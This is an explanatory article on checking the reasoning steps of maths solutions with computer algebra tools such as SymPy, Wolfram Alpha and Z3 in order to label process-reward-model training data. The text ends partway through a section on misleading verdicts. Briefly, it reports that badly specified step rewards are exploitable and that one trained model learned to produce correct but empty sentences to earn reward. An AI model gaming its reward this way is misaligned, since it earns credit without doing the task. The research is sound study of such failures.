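# Checking reasoning steps with computer algebra tools when labelling reward-model data

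## What a step label is and where a computer algebra tool comes in

A process reward model scores each step of a written solution, usually a language model's solution to a mathematics problem. To train one, developers need example solutions in which every step has a step label, which marks it as right or wrong. They can produce these labels by extracting the mathematical claim from a step, sending it as a query to a computer algebra system (CAS) such as SymPy or the engine behind Wolfram Alpha, and labelling the step according to the result. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) give the fullest published example in *GroundedPRM*. They used Wolfram Alpha to help label about 40,000 samples and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on them.

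Computer algebra software is appealing because its algebra is exact. However, it takes formulas as input, and a reasoning step is mostly prose. If the step is translated into the wrong query, a correct answer to that query can still lead to a wrong label.

### Scoring answers and scoring steps

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, illustrate step labelling with a school problem. The denominator of a fraction is 7 less than 3 times the numerator, and the fraction equals 2/5. What is the numerator? The answer is 14. Suppose a language model writes this instead:

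1. Call the numerator x.
2. The denominator is 3x − 7.
3. So x/(3x − 7) = 2/5.
4. Cross-multiplying, 5x = 2(3x − 7).
5. So 5x = 6x − 7.
6. So x = 7.

The slip is in line 5, where 2(3x − 7) should have become 6x − 14. An outcome reward model learns from final answers alone. It may read the whole solution when scoring it, but in training this solution has a single label, "wrong", because 7 is not 14. That label doesn't distinguish line 5 from the four correct lines above it. A process reward model gets a label for each line, so its training data can mark lines 1 to 4 right and line 5 wrong.

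Developers typically build such a model by adding a small output layer to a language model, as *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning* (2026) describes. The layer produces a number r between 0 and 1 for each step, and training brings r close to the label y (1 for right, 0 for wrong) by minimising the cross-entropy:

loss = −Σ [ y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r) ], summed over the steps.

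The formula has no term for uncertainty about the label y. If line 5 is labelled 1 by mistake, training raises its score exactly as it would for a correct line.

Both kinds of reward model can be used for best-of-N selection, where a language model writes many solutions to one problem and the reward model picks the best. Lightman and colleagues scored each solution by multiplying the probabilities that its steps were right. Choosing from 1,860 solutions per problem, their process reward model picked a correct one for 78.2% of 500 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems.

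Process scores are also available before a solution is complete, so they can guide search. In one GroundedPRM experiment, a language model proposed eight candidates for the next step, the reward model kept the highest-scoring one, and the procedure repeated until an answer appeared.

The remaining use is reinforcement learning, in which a model writes solutions and training shifts it towards those that earn reward. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) gave a reward at the end of each step, which raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 77.9% to 84.1% on the grade-school problems of GSM8K. Rewarding only the whole solution, with an outcome reward model, raised accuracy to 81.8%.

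Outcome rewards are still cheaper, and much recent progress relies on them. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, credit reinforcement learning on automatically checkable outcomes with large gains in mathematics and code. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) had already sensibly distinguished tasks where only the final answer matters, for which outcome feedback is enough, from tasks where the reasoning itself has to be right, for which process feedback helps. Solutions with correct answers contain wrong steps more often than one might expect. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, asked people with doctoral-level mathematics to look for errors in solutions by twelve open models. Among solutions with a correct final answer, 3.5% of those to GSM8K problems contained a wrong step,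 compared with 51.8% of those to olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that process rewards, which score individual steps, are harder to collect than outcome rewards and, if badly specified, easier for a model to exploit during training. The source of the step labels therefore matters a great deal.

### Four sources of step labels

The best-known early set of step labels, PRM800K, came from human annotators. Lightman and colleagues had people mark each step positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for steps that were subtly misleading, or valid but a poor idea. The training set holds 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Annotators stopped at the first wrong step, and the researchers favoured solutions that reached a wrong answer but scored well with their current reward model, because those were the most useful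 for improving it. PRM800K dates from 2023 and still serves as a baseline, but few groups can pay for another like it, and harder problems need more expert annotators.

Rollout labelling, or Monte Carlo estimation, needs only an answer key. Wang and colleagues take a solution up to and including the step in question, have a language model finish it n times, and count:

label = (number of continuations that reach the known answer) / n.

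They used n = 8 continuations per step. The soft label is the fraction of these that reach the answer. The hard label, which they used for training, marks a step right if at least one continuation reaches the answer and wrong if none does.

This method can mislabel steps in the fraction problem. Line 5, 5x = 6x − 7, is false, but suppose that in three of eight continuations the model returns to the equation in line 3, solves it again and gets the correct answer, 14. The soft label would be 3/8 and the hard label 1, so the wrong step would count as right. Line 4 is correct, but if the model that writes the continuations habitually multiplies only the first term in a bracket, all eight continuations from that line may turn 2(3x − 7) into 6x − 7 and end at 7. Line 4 would then get a label of 0 because of mistakes made after it. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical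 Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) attribute the problem to using the share of successful continuations as the label. That share estimates the chance of future success, which is what a value model should do, whereas a process reward model should judge the step already written.

An LLM judge is a language model instructed to label each step as right or wrong. The same group, at Alibaba, used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to label the steps of 860,000 solutions. A judge can assess any kind of step, including prose, without an answer key, but it can also approve a mistake that is fluently written. In an example from the GroundedPRM paper, a solution adds nine quiz scores and gets 570. The correct total is 630, but GPT-4o, acting as judge, repeated the sum and approved it. This example was hand-picked and uses a model from 2024, so it doesn't give an error rate, but a calculator would catch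 this kind of mistake.

A tool check uses a computer algebra tool to test a step. One GroundedPRM example asks for x and y such that x + y = 20 and 60x − 30y = 660. A step substitutes 20 − x for y and concludes that x = 14. The Wolfram Alpha query `Solve[{x + y == 20, 60x - 30y == 660}, {x, y}]` returns x = 14 and y = 6, so the step passes. A language model still reads the tool's answer and gives the verdict, but the answer gives it better evidence. GroundedPRM then combines these verdicts with the correctness of final answers to make its training labels.

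Tool checks are the least established of these sources. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) lists human annotation, rollouts and automated judging as the common ways to obtain step-level signals, and does not include tools. But exact checkers are becoming more common. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) have a model write every step of a proof twice, in English and for Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs. After a second model has sorted out failures that concern only the formal syntax, the result of the Lean check becomes the label of the English sentence. Input for a CAS takes much less work to prepare than input for Lean, but a CAS check establishes less.

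### What a computer algebra system does

A CAS works with symbols and exact numbers, whereas a pocket calculator works with decimals. It keeps 1/3 as a fraction and the square root of 2 as a root until the user asks for digits. It can expand and factor expressions, solve equations, differentiate, integrate, and test whether two expressions are equal. To check line 5 of the fraction problem, one can have it simplify 2(3x − 7) − (6x − 7). The result is −7 rather than zero, so the two expressions differ and the expansion is wrong.

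SymPy, a free Python library, accepts only its own notation, so whoever writes the query has to decide what each symbol means. Wolfram Alpha, an online service, also accepts questions in English or loose mathematical notation, which it must interpret before computing. This helps when a language model writes untidy queries, but the interpretation can be wrong. For example, many school texts use "log" for the logarithm to base 10, so that log 100 = 2. Wolfram Alpha by default takes "log" as the natural logarithm, which gives about 4.6, and offers base 10 as an alternative reading. A labelling program that reads only the number would reject a correct step. SymPy also uses the natural logarithm by default, but this is a fixed rule of its notation, and a query for base 10 is written as `log(100, 10)`.

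Zhang and Wu's team chose Wolfram Alpha because it is good at solving equations and checking equivalence, and they note that SymPy could replace it. Their `Solve` query is already in formal notation, which removes most of the guesswork about its meaning, but the query may still not match the step.

### Three meanings of a right step

People who label steps can mean different things by "right", and the four sources do not measure the same one.

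A step can be judged true or false as stated, without the rest of the solution. For example, one solution in the ProcessBench collection uses the rule cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which is false because at θ = 30° the left side is √3/2 and the right side is −√3/2.

A step can also be correct in the sense that it follows from the earlier steps, whether or not it is true. In the fraction problem, x = 7 follows from 5x = 6x − 7, although it is false of the fraction. A solution that jumped from "call the numerator x" straight to "so x = 14" would state a truth without justifying it. For proofs, what matters is whether a step follows, and LeanPRM marks a true but inadequately justified step as wrong. ProcessBench is more lenient and counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution.

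Finally, a step can be useful for reaching the answer. After a correct line 5x = 6x − 14, the line 15x = 18x − 42 is true and follows from it, but brings the solver no closer to the answer. Rollout labels are meant to measure usefulness. Wang and colleagues define a step's quality as its potential to lead to the correct answer. Most other labels are not, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that process labels concern the correctness of the step and need not show whether the model is on the right path. This difference matters when a model is trained on the scores. In question-answering experiments, *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) rewarded each sentence that was faithful to a source text, and the model learned to produce correct sentences that added no information. *GPRM* (2026) therefore uses its reward model to assess whether each step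 is logically and computationally correct, whether later steps make reasonable use of it, and whether it still serves the problem.

A CAS can test the first meaning directly, provided the step contains a formula or something that translates into one. It can test the second only if the move from one line to the next is algebraic and the query includes the earlier line as an assumption. Line 6 of the fraction problem passes if the software solves 5x = 6x − 7, which gives x = 7, but fails if it solves x/(3x − 7) = 2/5, which gives x = 14. Both results are correct, but the first is about the inference and the second is about the problem. The GroundedPRM query above also tests the step against the problem, since it solves the original equations. It would have returned the same answer if the step had made a substitution error and still written x = 14.

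A CAS cannot check some other inferences on its own. Line 2 turns "7 less than 3 times the numerator" into 3x − 7, and a CAS can check that formula only if someone has independently translated the English sentence. It also cannot test whether a step is useful, because that depends on where the solution is going.

### The ProcessBench test

Researchers mostly use ProcessBench to test whether a reward model has learned to spot wrong steps. It contains 3,400 solutions to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two olympiad-level sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. For each solution, the model must identify the first wrong step or confirm that there is none. A step counts as wrong if it contains a faulty calculation, an invalid deduction, a misunderstood concept, or an omission that undermines the solution. Zheng and colleagues dropped any solution on which no three of five annotators agreed. They discarded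 about 30% overall, so the solutions that are hardest to judge may be under-represented.

The test stops at the first error because a later step can follow correctly from the earlier ones and still be false. For example, if one step computes x = 2 when x should be 3, a later step can apply the rules of algebra correctly to x = 2 and get a false result. Among training sets, PRM800K has no labels past the first error, while LeanPRM marks every step after it as wrong.

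The score has two ingredients. One is accuracy on flawed solutions, the share in which the model names exactly the right step. The other is accuracy on correct solutions, the share that it passes without a false alarm. The F1 score is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2ab / (a + b).

On the MATH part of the test, GroundedPRM scores 36.0 on flawed solutions and 67.5 on correct ones, so

F1 = 2 × 36.0 × 67.5 / (36.0 + 67.5) = 4860 / 103.5 ≈ 47.0.

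The ordinary average would be 51.8. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower figure, so a model can't score well by approving everything. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, for example, passed every correct GSM8K solution but found the error in only 15.5% of the flawed ones, for an F1 of 26.8. The MATH part has 594 flawed and 406 correct solutions, so GroundedPRM located the error in roughly 214 of the flawed ones and raised a false alarm on roughly 132 of the correct ones.

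Those numbers are low by late-2026 standards. GroundedPRM's F1 averages 39.7 across all four parts of the test. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues report averages between 79.8 and 84.9 for four commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, which they prompted to check steps but did not train for the task. Qwen3-4B, a small open model also not trained for the task, averaged 74.3.

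## Turning a reasoning step into a claim the tool can check

Suppose a problem asks for all real x with x² − 5x + 6 = 0, and a solution contains this line:

x² − 5x + 6 = 0, so (x − 2)(x − 3) = 0, so x = 2 or x = 3.

A step containing the equation x² − 5x + 6 = 0 is not ready to send to SymPy. The equation holds for two values of x and fails for all others, so it is neither true nor false on its own. The labeller first has to work out what the step asserts. The procedure is to split the solution into steps, find the claims in each step, attach the assumptions each claim needs, and write the query.

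### From a line of text to a query

Language models usually separate their steps with line breaks or numbers, but the steps vary a lot in size. The quadratic line could reasonably count as one step or as three. In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) used language models to check competition solutions step by step. They joined any step shorter than 12 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) to the next, so that each piece held enough to judge. In GroundedPRM, Zhang and colleagues had the model write one step at a time, each with a stated objective and an action, so they had no finished text to split. The size of a step affects its label, because a long step may contain five claims, one of them false, and a very short step may contain no claim at all.

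It contains three claims:

- An identity: x² − 5x + 6 equals (x − 2)(x − 3) for every x. The solution never writes this equation, but the first "so" depends on it.
- An implication: if (x − 2)(x − 3) = 0, then x = 2 or x = 3.
- A completeness claim: 2 and 3 are real roots of the original equation, and it has no others.

The identity needs no assumptions beyond x being a number. The implication needs the factored equation as a premise, and the completeness claim needs the original equation and the restriction to real numbers. Finding the right premises in a longer solution takes some work. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (2025) uses a language model to pick out the earlier steps that are necessary and sufficient for the current one, then to check the current step against those alone. This can also separate a step that contains a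 mistake from one that follows correctly from a mistaken premise.

In *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving*, Zhou and Zhang (2025) have a model rewrite the whole solution in a simple formal language. Each statement becomes a fact, an assumption, a definition, a theorem or a conclusion, and the checker receives each conclusion with only its own premises. In almost all of their solutions, no conclusion had more than four premises, so a query can stay short even near the end of a long derivation. *VeryTrace* (2026) similarly prompts a model to sort steps into "assume", "deduce", "compute" and "conclude" and to list the facts and earlier steps each one depends on.

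Advanced proofs also rely on results from outside the solution. The template in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) has a separate place for these, where the checker must write the exact statement used, a proof or source, and the reason it applies. If that support is missing, the step counts as only conditionally established.

With the premises in place, each claim in the quadratic line gets its own query. For the identity, SymPy can expand the difference between the two sides:

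`expand((x - 2)*(x - 3) - (x**2 - 5*x + 6))`

The result is 0, so the two sides agree. For the implication, one can look for a counterexample, here in the notation of Wolfram's software:

`Reduce[(x - 2)(x - 3) == 0 && x != 2 && x != 3, x]`

The result is `False`, which means that no number satisfies the factored equation without being 2 or 3. For completeness, SymPy solves the original equation over the real numbers:

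`solveset(x**2 - 5*x + 6, x, S.Reals)`

It returns the set {2, 3}, and the labelling program compares that set with the one in the solution.

The last two queries can disagree when an earlier line is wrong, as the two queries for line 6 of the fraction problem did. Suppose the solver had factored incorrectly and written "(x − 1)(x − 6) = 0, so x = 1 or x = 6". The identity query would leave −2x instead of 0, and the completeness query would return {2, 3} instead of {1, 6}. The implication query would still pass, because 1 and 6 are the only roots of the wrong product. A labeller who ran only the completeness query would know that the answer was wrong but not which step was wrong.

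### Which claims a tool can test

| Type of claim | Example | What to ask the tool | Can the tool settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical equality | 17² = 289 | Compute both sides | Yes |
| Algebraic identity | x² − 5x + 6 = (x − 2)(x − 3) | Is the difference zero? | Usually |
| Solution of an equation | x = 2 solves x² − 5x + 6 = 0 | Substitute 2 for x | Usually |
| Inequality | x² + 1 ≥ 2x for all real x | Is there a counterexample? | Often, for polynomials in a few variables |
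| Completeness | 2 and 3 are all the roots | Solve, then compare the sets | Only if the tool can find the full set |
| Definition | Let x be the price of a ticket | Nothing; add it to the assumptions | No |
| Choice of strategy | Try factoring | Nothing | No |

An inequality between particular numbers is easier to check than one that should hold for every value of a variable. One GroundedPRM example asks for a fraction between 5/9 and 4/7 with certain other properties, and a solution proposes 26/41. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, accepted this, although 26/41 (about 0.634) is greater than 4/7 (about 0.571). A CAS settles that comparison at once. For an inequality that should hold for all x, testing values can find a counterexample but can't prove that none exists.

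Although a definition can't be false, it may not match the problem. If the problem gives the price of two tickets and the solution uses that amount for x, the price of one ticket, every later query may pass even though the answer is wrong. A CAS can't catch this on its own, as with line 2 of the fraction problem.

The tool is even less able to check the choice of strategy. *Neuro-symbolic PRM* (2026) gives an example from physics in which a step uses momentum where the problem calls for kinetic energy. The step passes every symbolic check because its algebra is correct, even though it applies the wrong principle. The system therefore uses a symbolic checker for the mathematics and a process reward model to judge only whether the steps that pass suit the problem. To train that model on steps that were mathematically valid but wrong for the problem, the developers had GPT-5.2 choose a plausible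 wrong idea and a symbolic engine carry it out without arithmetic mistakes.

Guo's team sorted reasoning errors into five kinds: guessing from examples, circular reasoning, mishandled inequalities, calculation errors and other logical fallacies. They left calculation errors out of their model's instructions because a function call can often deal with them. A CAS can also catch some mishandled inequalities. It is little help with guessing or circular reasoning, because every formula may still be true.

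### Extracting claims with text patterns

The cheapest way to find claims uses no language model at all. Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026), in *Catch It Where It Happens*, wrote a program that reads a solution while a model is still writing it. The program picks out each finished formula with regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text. It splits a chained equality such as a = b = c into a = b and b = c. Then it discards three groups of equations:

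- those with a single symbol alone on one side, such as x = θ/A, which are usually definitions;
- those that are too short or empty to be worth checking;
- those whose two sides contain different variables, such as x² + 2x + 1 = 0, which are usually conditions to solve.

SymPy evaluates both sides of each remaining equation and compares the numbers. If they differ, the program stops the model, deletes anything written after the faulty step, and adds a note giving the two values. The model then redoes the step. The program can interrupt the model at most three times per question. It never reads the problem statement, and it checks each equation without using the lines before it.

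Elimelech's team tested this on 2,700 easy-to-intermediate problems from *ASyMOB* (2025), a benchmark of purely symbolic problems such as integrals, limits and differential equations. Three open models attempted each problem five times with the checker and five times without. With the checker, accuracy rose from 62.4% to 68.0% for Qwen3-30B, from 45.2% to 48.2% for Gemma-4-12B and from 23.4% to 24.8% for Qwen3-4B. Each check took 22 to 25 milliseconds of CPU time, and answers became 6 to 7% longer. Accuracy rose by 6.0 to 10.2 percentage points on answers in which the checker found a disagreement, and showed no clear change on the others.

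ASyMOB suits this method well because its solutions consist largely of equations. Even so, the checker found a violation in only 22 to 72% of the wrong answers, depending on the model. Some mistakes were presumably in prose, and the filters remove others. They would discard all four equations in the quadratic line, because x² − 5x + 6 = 0 and (x − 2)(x − 3) = 0 have a variable on the left and none on the right, and x = 2 and x = 3 each have a bare symbol on one side. If the solver had written "x² − 5x + 6 = (x − 2)(x − 3) = 0" instead, the program would have split the chain and checked the identity. The mathematics is the same, so coverage depends partly on how the equations are laid out.

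The filters would also miss a real error from the GroundedPRM paper. A problem gives the values of ab + cd, ac + bd and ad + bc, which add up to 210. The solution adds them correctly, then wrongly halves the total and writes ab + ac + ad + bc + bd + cd = 105. The program would drop this equation because it has letters on one side and only a number on the other. Even if the program kept the equation, it couldn't show that it is false without the three values given in the problem.

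The checker can also flag a correct step, which matters more for labelling than it did in this experiment. A false alarm during correction gives the model a little extra work, but in training data it would label a correct step as wrong. The checker flagged 53 to 55% of Qwen3-30B's answers, but only 37.6% of that model's unassisted answers were wrong. Even if it caught 72% of the wrong ones, the highest rate for any of the three models, those would make up about 27% of all answers. So about half or more of the flagged answers would have reached the correct result. Some of those flags probably caught real slips that the model later repaired. Others may have been false alarms, since Elimelech and colleagues acknowledge that their checker can reject claims that hold only under a problem's own assumptions. The published figures don't separate the two.

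### Extracting claims with a language model

In *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction*, Zou, Wei and colleagues (2026) have a language model read a complete draft solution and list its "key claims" in order. A key claim is a proposition that a checker can test independently. A single step may yield several claims, or only part of the support for one.

The model also adds claims that the solution leaves unstated, which text patterns can't find. When a problem asks for all solutions, a complete count or the best possible value, the list must include a claim that the answer meets that requirement. Suppose the draft solution to x² = 4 gives only x = 2. Substituting 2 into the equation finds no error, but the added claim that {2} is the full set of real solutions fails because the full set is {−2, 2}.

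A second prompt has the model check the claims in order. It judges simple logical points itself and sends computations to SymPy, to Python, or to Z3, a program that decides whether a set of constraints can all hold at once. Checking stops at the first failed claim. The model then summarises the evidence, reworks the solution from that point and starts another round of checks, for up to three rounds. *BiVerify* (2026) also uses an ordered list of key claims, and explicitly allows the list to include claims about domains and constraints. After one claim fails, it treats the later ones as unsupported.

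Zou's team tested their system on 170 competition problems with four models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, all with extended reasoning turned off. Their system raised average accuracy from 42.2% to 63.8%, correcting 152 wrong answers and making 5 correct answers wrong. The best competing method, Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own solution, reached 50.3%.

Part of that lead came from extra computation. With DeepSeek Flash, the system used about 89,000 tokens per problem, compared with 36,000 for Self-Refine. When the researchers capped both at 40,000 tokens beyond the initial answer, Self-Refine did better, at 59.4% against 54.7%. The system overtook Self-Refine at about 61,000 tokens.

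They also tested the system with one part removed at a time, using a newer version of DeepSeek Flash. The full system scored 77.1%. The score fell to 67.1% without the mathematical tools, 71.8% without the list of claims, and 72.4% without the instruction to look for omissions. The tools clearly helped, but the last two drops are only eight or nine problems out of 170, so they are at best weak evidence that the other two parts helped.

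The paper also contains a reliability proof. Write P for the conditions of the problem and c₁, …, cₙ for the key claims. Suppose that for every i,

P, c₁, …, cᵢ₋₁ together imply cᵢ.

The first claim then follows from the problem P alone, the second from P and the first claim, and so on, so by induction P implies all of them. If the claims also imply everything the problem requires of an answer, the answer is correct and complete.

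The proof is sound, but nearly all the difficulty is in meeting its two assumptions. The claims must cover everything that matters, and a claim must pass only when it follows from the problem and the earlier claims. The method relies on a language model to meet the first assumption and much of the second. In the experiments, the final answer was right in 75.4% of solutions that passed every claim at the first attempt and 62.6% of those that passed only after a correction.

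A correct computation can support a false claim that an answer is complete. In one failure, the task was to find every possible remainder when the whole-number part of n!/((n + 1)(n + 2)) is divided by 32. The verifier tested n = 1 to 50 and found four remainders missing from the model's answer. After the model added them, the verifier tested the same 50 values again and passed the answer with 11 remainders. The correct answer has 16, and n = 51 produces one of the missing ones. SymPy or Python can list the remainders for any range, but a separate argument has to show that the range is large enough to include them all.

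### Using these methods for labels

Elimelech's program corrects a solution while the model is writing it, and Zou's revises a finished draft before returning an answer. Neither labels training data. Both succeed if the final answer is right, but a labeller needs a correct verdict on each step.

The extraction methods can still be used here, for different kinds of claims. Text patterns are fast and give the same result every time, so they suit the arithmetic and identities in a large collection of solutions. If they find nothing to check in a step, it should count as unchecked rather than correct. A language model can handle the implications and completeness claims that the patterns miss, but it takes more compute and is more likely to invent a claim that the solution never made.

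A labeller also has to record which step each claim came from, which a correction system can do less precisely. An unstated completeness claim most naturally belongs to the step that presents the list of solutions as final. If the quadratic solution ends with "so x = 2", the labeller should attribute the missing root to that step, not to the factoring before it.

### Errors in translation

A correctly extracted claim can still become the wrong query, most easily through lost parentheses. A fraction bar groups x + 1 above it and x − 1 below it. If a program flattens this into `x + 1/x - 1`, SymPy will accept the input and divide only 1 by x. At x = 3, the fraction equals 2, but the flattened version equals about 2.33. A missing multiplication sign, as in `2(x + 1)`, does less harm in Python code because it usually produces an error rather than a verdict.

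Ambiguous notation is harder to catch. The symbol π usually means 3.14159…, but in number theory π(n) is the number of primes up to n. *Methods and Tools to Advance the Retrieval of Mathematical Knowledge* (2023) describes a translator that uses the surrounding text to recognise this meaning and writes `PrimePi[n]` for Mathematica, Wolfram's desktop system. Mathematica's own function for importing LaTeX, the standard typesetting language for mathematics, correctly translated only 9% of 95 formulas from Wikipedia. That test predates today's language models, and encyclopedia formulas are harder than school algebra, but it shows that a formula's appearance can be a poor guide to its meaning.

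The names of constants also differ between systems. *Automatic Mathematical Information Retrieval to Perform Translations up to Computer Algebra Systems* (2020) gives the example of γ, which should be translated as `EulerGamma` in Mathematica and `gamma` in Maple, another CAS, when it stands for Euler's constant, about 0.577. In SymPy, `gamma` is a function. *Semantic Preserving Bijective Mappings of Mathematical Formulae* (2021) points out that the base of natural logarithms is `E` in Mathematica, while Maple users have to write `exp(1)`. SymPy also reads `E` as this constant, so a physics solution that uses E for energy can end up with 2.718 in its place.

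A true claim can look false if the query omits an assumption. For example, √(x²) = x holds for positive x but not for negative x, so the tool will reject a correct step if the query doesn't state that x is a length. *SymCode* (Bagheri Nezhad, Li and Agrawal, 2025) deals with this by having a model declare assumptions when it creates a symbol, as in `symbols('x', positive=True)`. The model must also substitute its solutions back into the original equations and remove any that fall outside the domain.

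Adding an assumption the problem doesn't justify causes the opposite error. If the query declares x positive, SymPy returns only 2 for x² = 4, so an answer that omits −2 passes the completeness check. Bagheri Nezhad and colleagues warn that a program can pass all its checks simply because they are too weak.

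## Running the check and reading its outcome

After writing a query, the labeller has to choose a tool, run it and decide what the output means. Any CAS can confirm that x² − 5x + 6 = (x − 2)(x − 3). The choice of tool matters more when the claims are harder, or when someone plans to run hundreds of thousands of checks and train a model on the results.

### Choosing a tool

| Tool | What it can decide | Input | Speed | Can a run be repeated exactly? | Cost |
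|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolfram Alpha | Equations, identities, calculus, factual questions | English, LaTeX or formal notation | Up to 20 seconds by default | No, because the online service can change | 2,000 free non-commercial calls a month, then paid |
| Wolfram Engine | The same mathematics | Wolfram Language | No network delay; depends on the query | Yes, with a fixed version | Free for development only |
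| SymPy | Algebra, equations, calculus | Python | About 25 milliseconds for a simple numerical check | Yes, with a fixed version and random seed | Free |
| SageMath | The same, plus groups, graphs and number theory | Code based on Python | Depends on the query | Yes, on the same terms as SymPy | Free |
| Z3 | Whether a set of constraints can all hold | Python or its own notation | Milliseconds to no answer at all | Yes, on the same terms as SymPy | Free |

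The Wolfram Engine is the program inside Wolfram Alpha and Mathematica, and developers can run it on their own machines. SageMath offers more than school algebra requires, including access to specialist programs such as GAP for group theory and PARI/GP for number theory.

Z3 checks a claim by looking for a counterexample. To check that x² + 1 ≥ 2x for all real x, one gives it the constraint x² + 1 < 2x, with x real. It returns `unsat`, which means no such x exists, so the inequality holds. If the claim were false, Z3 would normally return `sat` and a value of x for which the inequality fails. It can also return `unknown` if it can't decide. Z3 can never settle some questions about whole-number solutions of polynomial equations, because no general method for them exists, and it is weak on sines and logarithms.

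Even a local tool can give different results on different days if the labeller sets a time limit. A query that takes 4.9 seconds on an idle machine may exceed a five-second limit on a busy one.

### Calls, costs and terms of use

Suppose a developer wants to label 40,000 solutions of eight steps each, with one query per step:

40,000 × 8 = 320,000 queries.

This is a low estimate. A step like the quadratic line needs three queries, which would bring the total close to a million. Some checked solutions are also discarded. Zhang and colleagues threw out incomplete and inconsistent ones before arriving at about 40,000 samples.

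Elimelech and colleagues measured 25 milliseconds per SymPy check. At that speed, 320,000 checks take a little over two hours on one processor core. Their checks were numerical comparisons, and solving equations can take much longer. The estimate also leaves out the time a language model needs to write the queries.

With Wolfram Alpha, the limit on calls is a bigger problem than speed. At one second each, 320,000 calls made one after another would take under four days, or 74 days if every call ran to the default limit of 20 seconds. Wolfram gives developers up to 2,000 free non-commercial calls a month, so 320,000 would take 160 months, or more than 13 years. A personal subscription to Wolfram's software includes 6,000 calls a month, which cuts this to about four and a half years. The professional plan includes only 5,000. Subscribers can buy extra calls, according to Wolfram's *cloud credits*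 page, and commercial users of the API (the interface that programs use to send calls) pay by the number of calls.

A local Wolfram Engine avoids the monthly limits, but the free edition is for developing and testing software. Wolfram says a production licence for an engine built into a product typically costs $5 to $100 per copy. The hourly licences for batch computation on Wolfram's *service credits* page fit bulk labelling better.

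Wolfram's terms of use may rule out the project. The general terms (Wolfram, 2024) forbid customers to train or fine-tune AI models with its services, or to use data from those services to create training datasets. A set of correct-or-incorrect labels based on Wolfram Alpha's answers looks like such a dataset. Users of the free engine must follow the same general terms, and Wolfram separately forbids them to run it expressly to produce output for commercial or organisational use.

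A developer may be able to get round this restriction, because Wolfram says it may offer other licences for uses involving AI, and terms for a particular product override the general ones where they conflict. A developer who wants to label data this way should get written permission before sending the first query. Wolfram's commercial API terms also forbid applications to cache results, so without an exception the developer couldn't keep the answers behind the labels to review when a label seems wrong.

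SymPy, SageMath and Z3 have open-source licences that don't ban training models. SymPy is the sensible default for most projects, with Z3 or SageMath for the claims it can't settle.

### How a CAS decides that two expressions agree

SymPy's `==` operator is a poor test of an identity because it compares how two expressions are written. For example, `(x + 1)**2 == x**2 + 2*x + 1` gives `False` even though the two sides are equal for every x. The usual test is to simplify the difference between the two sides and see whether it is 0.

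If the simplified difference isn't 0, the two expressions may still be equal. For example, √(5 + 2√6) = √2 + √3, as squaring both sides confirms, but a program will reduce the difference to 0 only if it applies the right rule for nested roots. Richardson's theorem (1968) covers expressions built from the rational numbers, π, ln 2 and a variable x using addition, multiplication, composition, and the sine, exponential and absolute-value functions. It shows that no algorithm can decide, for every such expression, whether it equals zero for all x. However many rules programmers add, a program that never accepts a false identity will therefore fail to confirm some true ones. Polynomials don't have this problem, because expanding them always shows whether they are equal.

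Simplification often fails to reduce the difference between two equivalent expressions to zero. In *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics*, Snopov and Magai (2026) gave language models research-level problems and checked each answer by simplifying its difference from the correct one in SymPy. This check accepted 39.2% of 3,990 answers. A panel of three language models then reviewed the rest and accepted another 747, nearly all of them correct answers written in a different form. Simplification had therefore missed about a third of the roughly 2,300 answers finally counted as correct. The panel may have made mistakes, and steps in school algebra are easier to simplify than research-level answers. Still, a labeller who treated every nonzero difference as an error would mark many correct steps as wrong.

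Evaluating both sides at a few points avoids much of this trouble. A single point where they differ refutes an identity. For example, the common mistake (x + y)³ = x³ + y³ fails at x = 2 and y = 5, where the left side is 343 and the right side is 133.

Agreement at one point could be luck. For polynomials, the Schwartz–Zippel lemma limits how much luck is possible. Let P be a polynomial of total degree d that is not zero everywhere, and draw the value of each variable at random from a finite set S, with every member equally likely. Then

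probability that P = 0 at the chosen point ≤ d / |S|,

where |S| is the number of values in S. In the example, the difference between the two sides is 3xy(x + y), which has degree 3. If x and y are random whole numbers from 0 to 999, the chance of missing the mistake is at most 3/1000. The actual chance is about 2 in 1,000, because the difference is zero only when x or y is 0. With two independent draws, the limit falls to (3/1000)², or 9 in a million.

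The lemma requires exact arithmetic, which a CAS can do with whole numbers and fractions. The lemma also doesn't extend to other functions. For example, sin(πx) = 0 holds at every whole number, so a program that tested only whole numbers would accept it as an identity. Elimelech's team use a checker that compares sampled values within a numerical tolerance, and they therefore define "holds" as agreement in the checks performed, not as proof.

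The two methods work well together. The program first simplifies the difference between the two sides and accepts the identity if it gets 0. Otherwise it evaluates both sides at several points that satisfy the problem's assumptions. If the sides clearly disagree at any point, the claim is false, and the program can save that point as evidence. If they agree at every point tested, the claim is very likely true, but the record should show that the support is numerical.

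### When the literal verdict misleads

A correct comparison can still give the wrong verdict on a step. If the query doesn't state that x is a length, √(x²) = x passes if the program happens to sample only positive values and fails if it samples a negative one.

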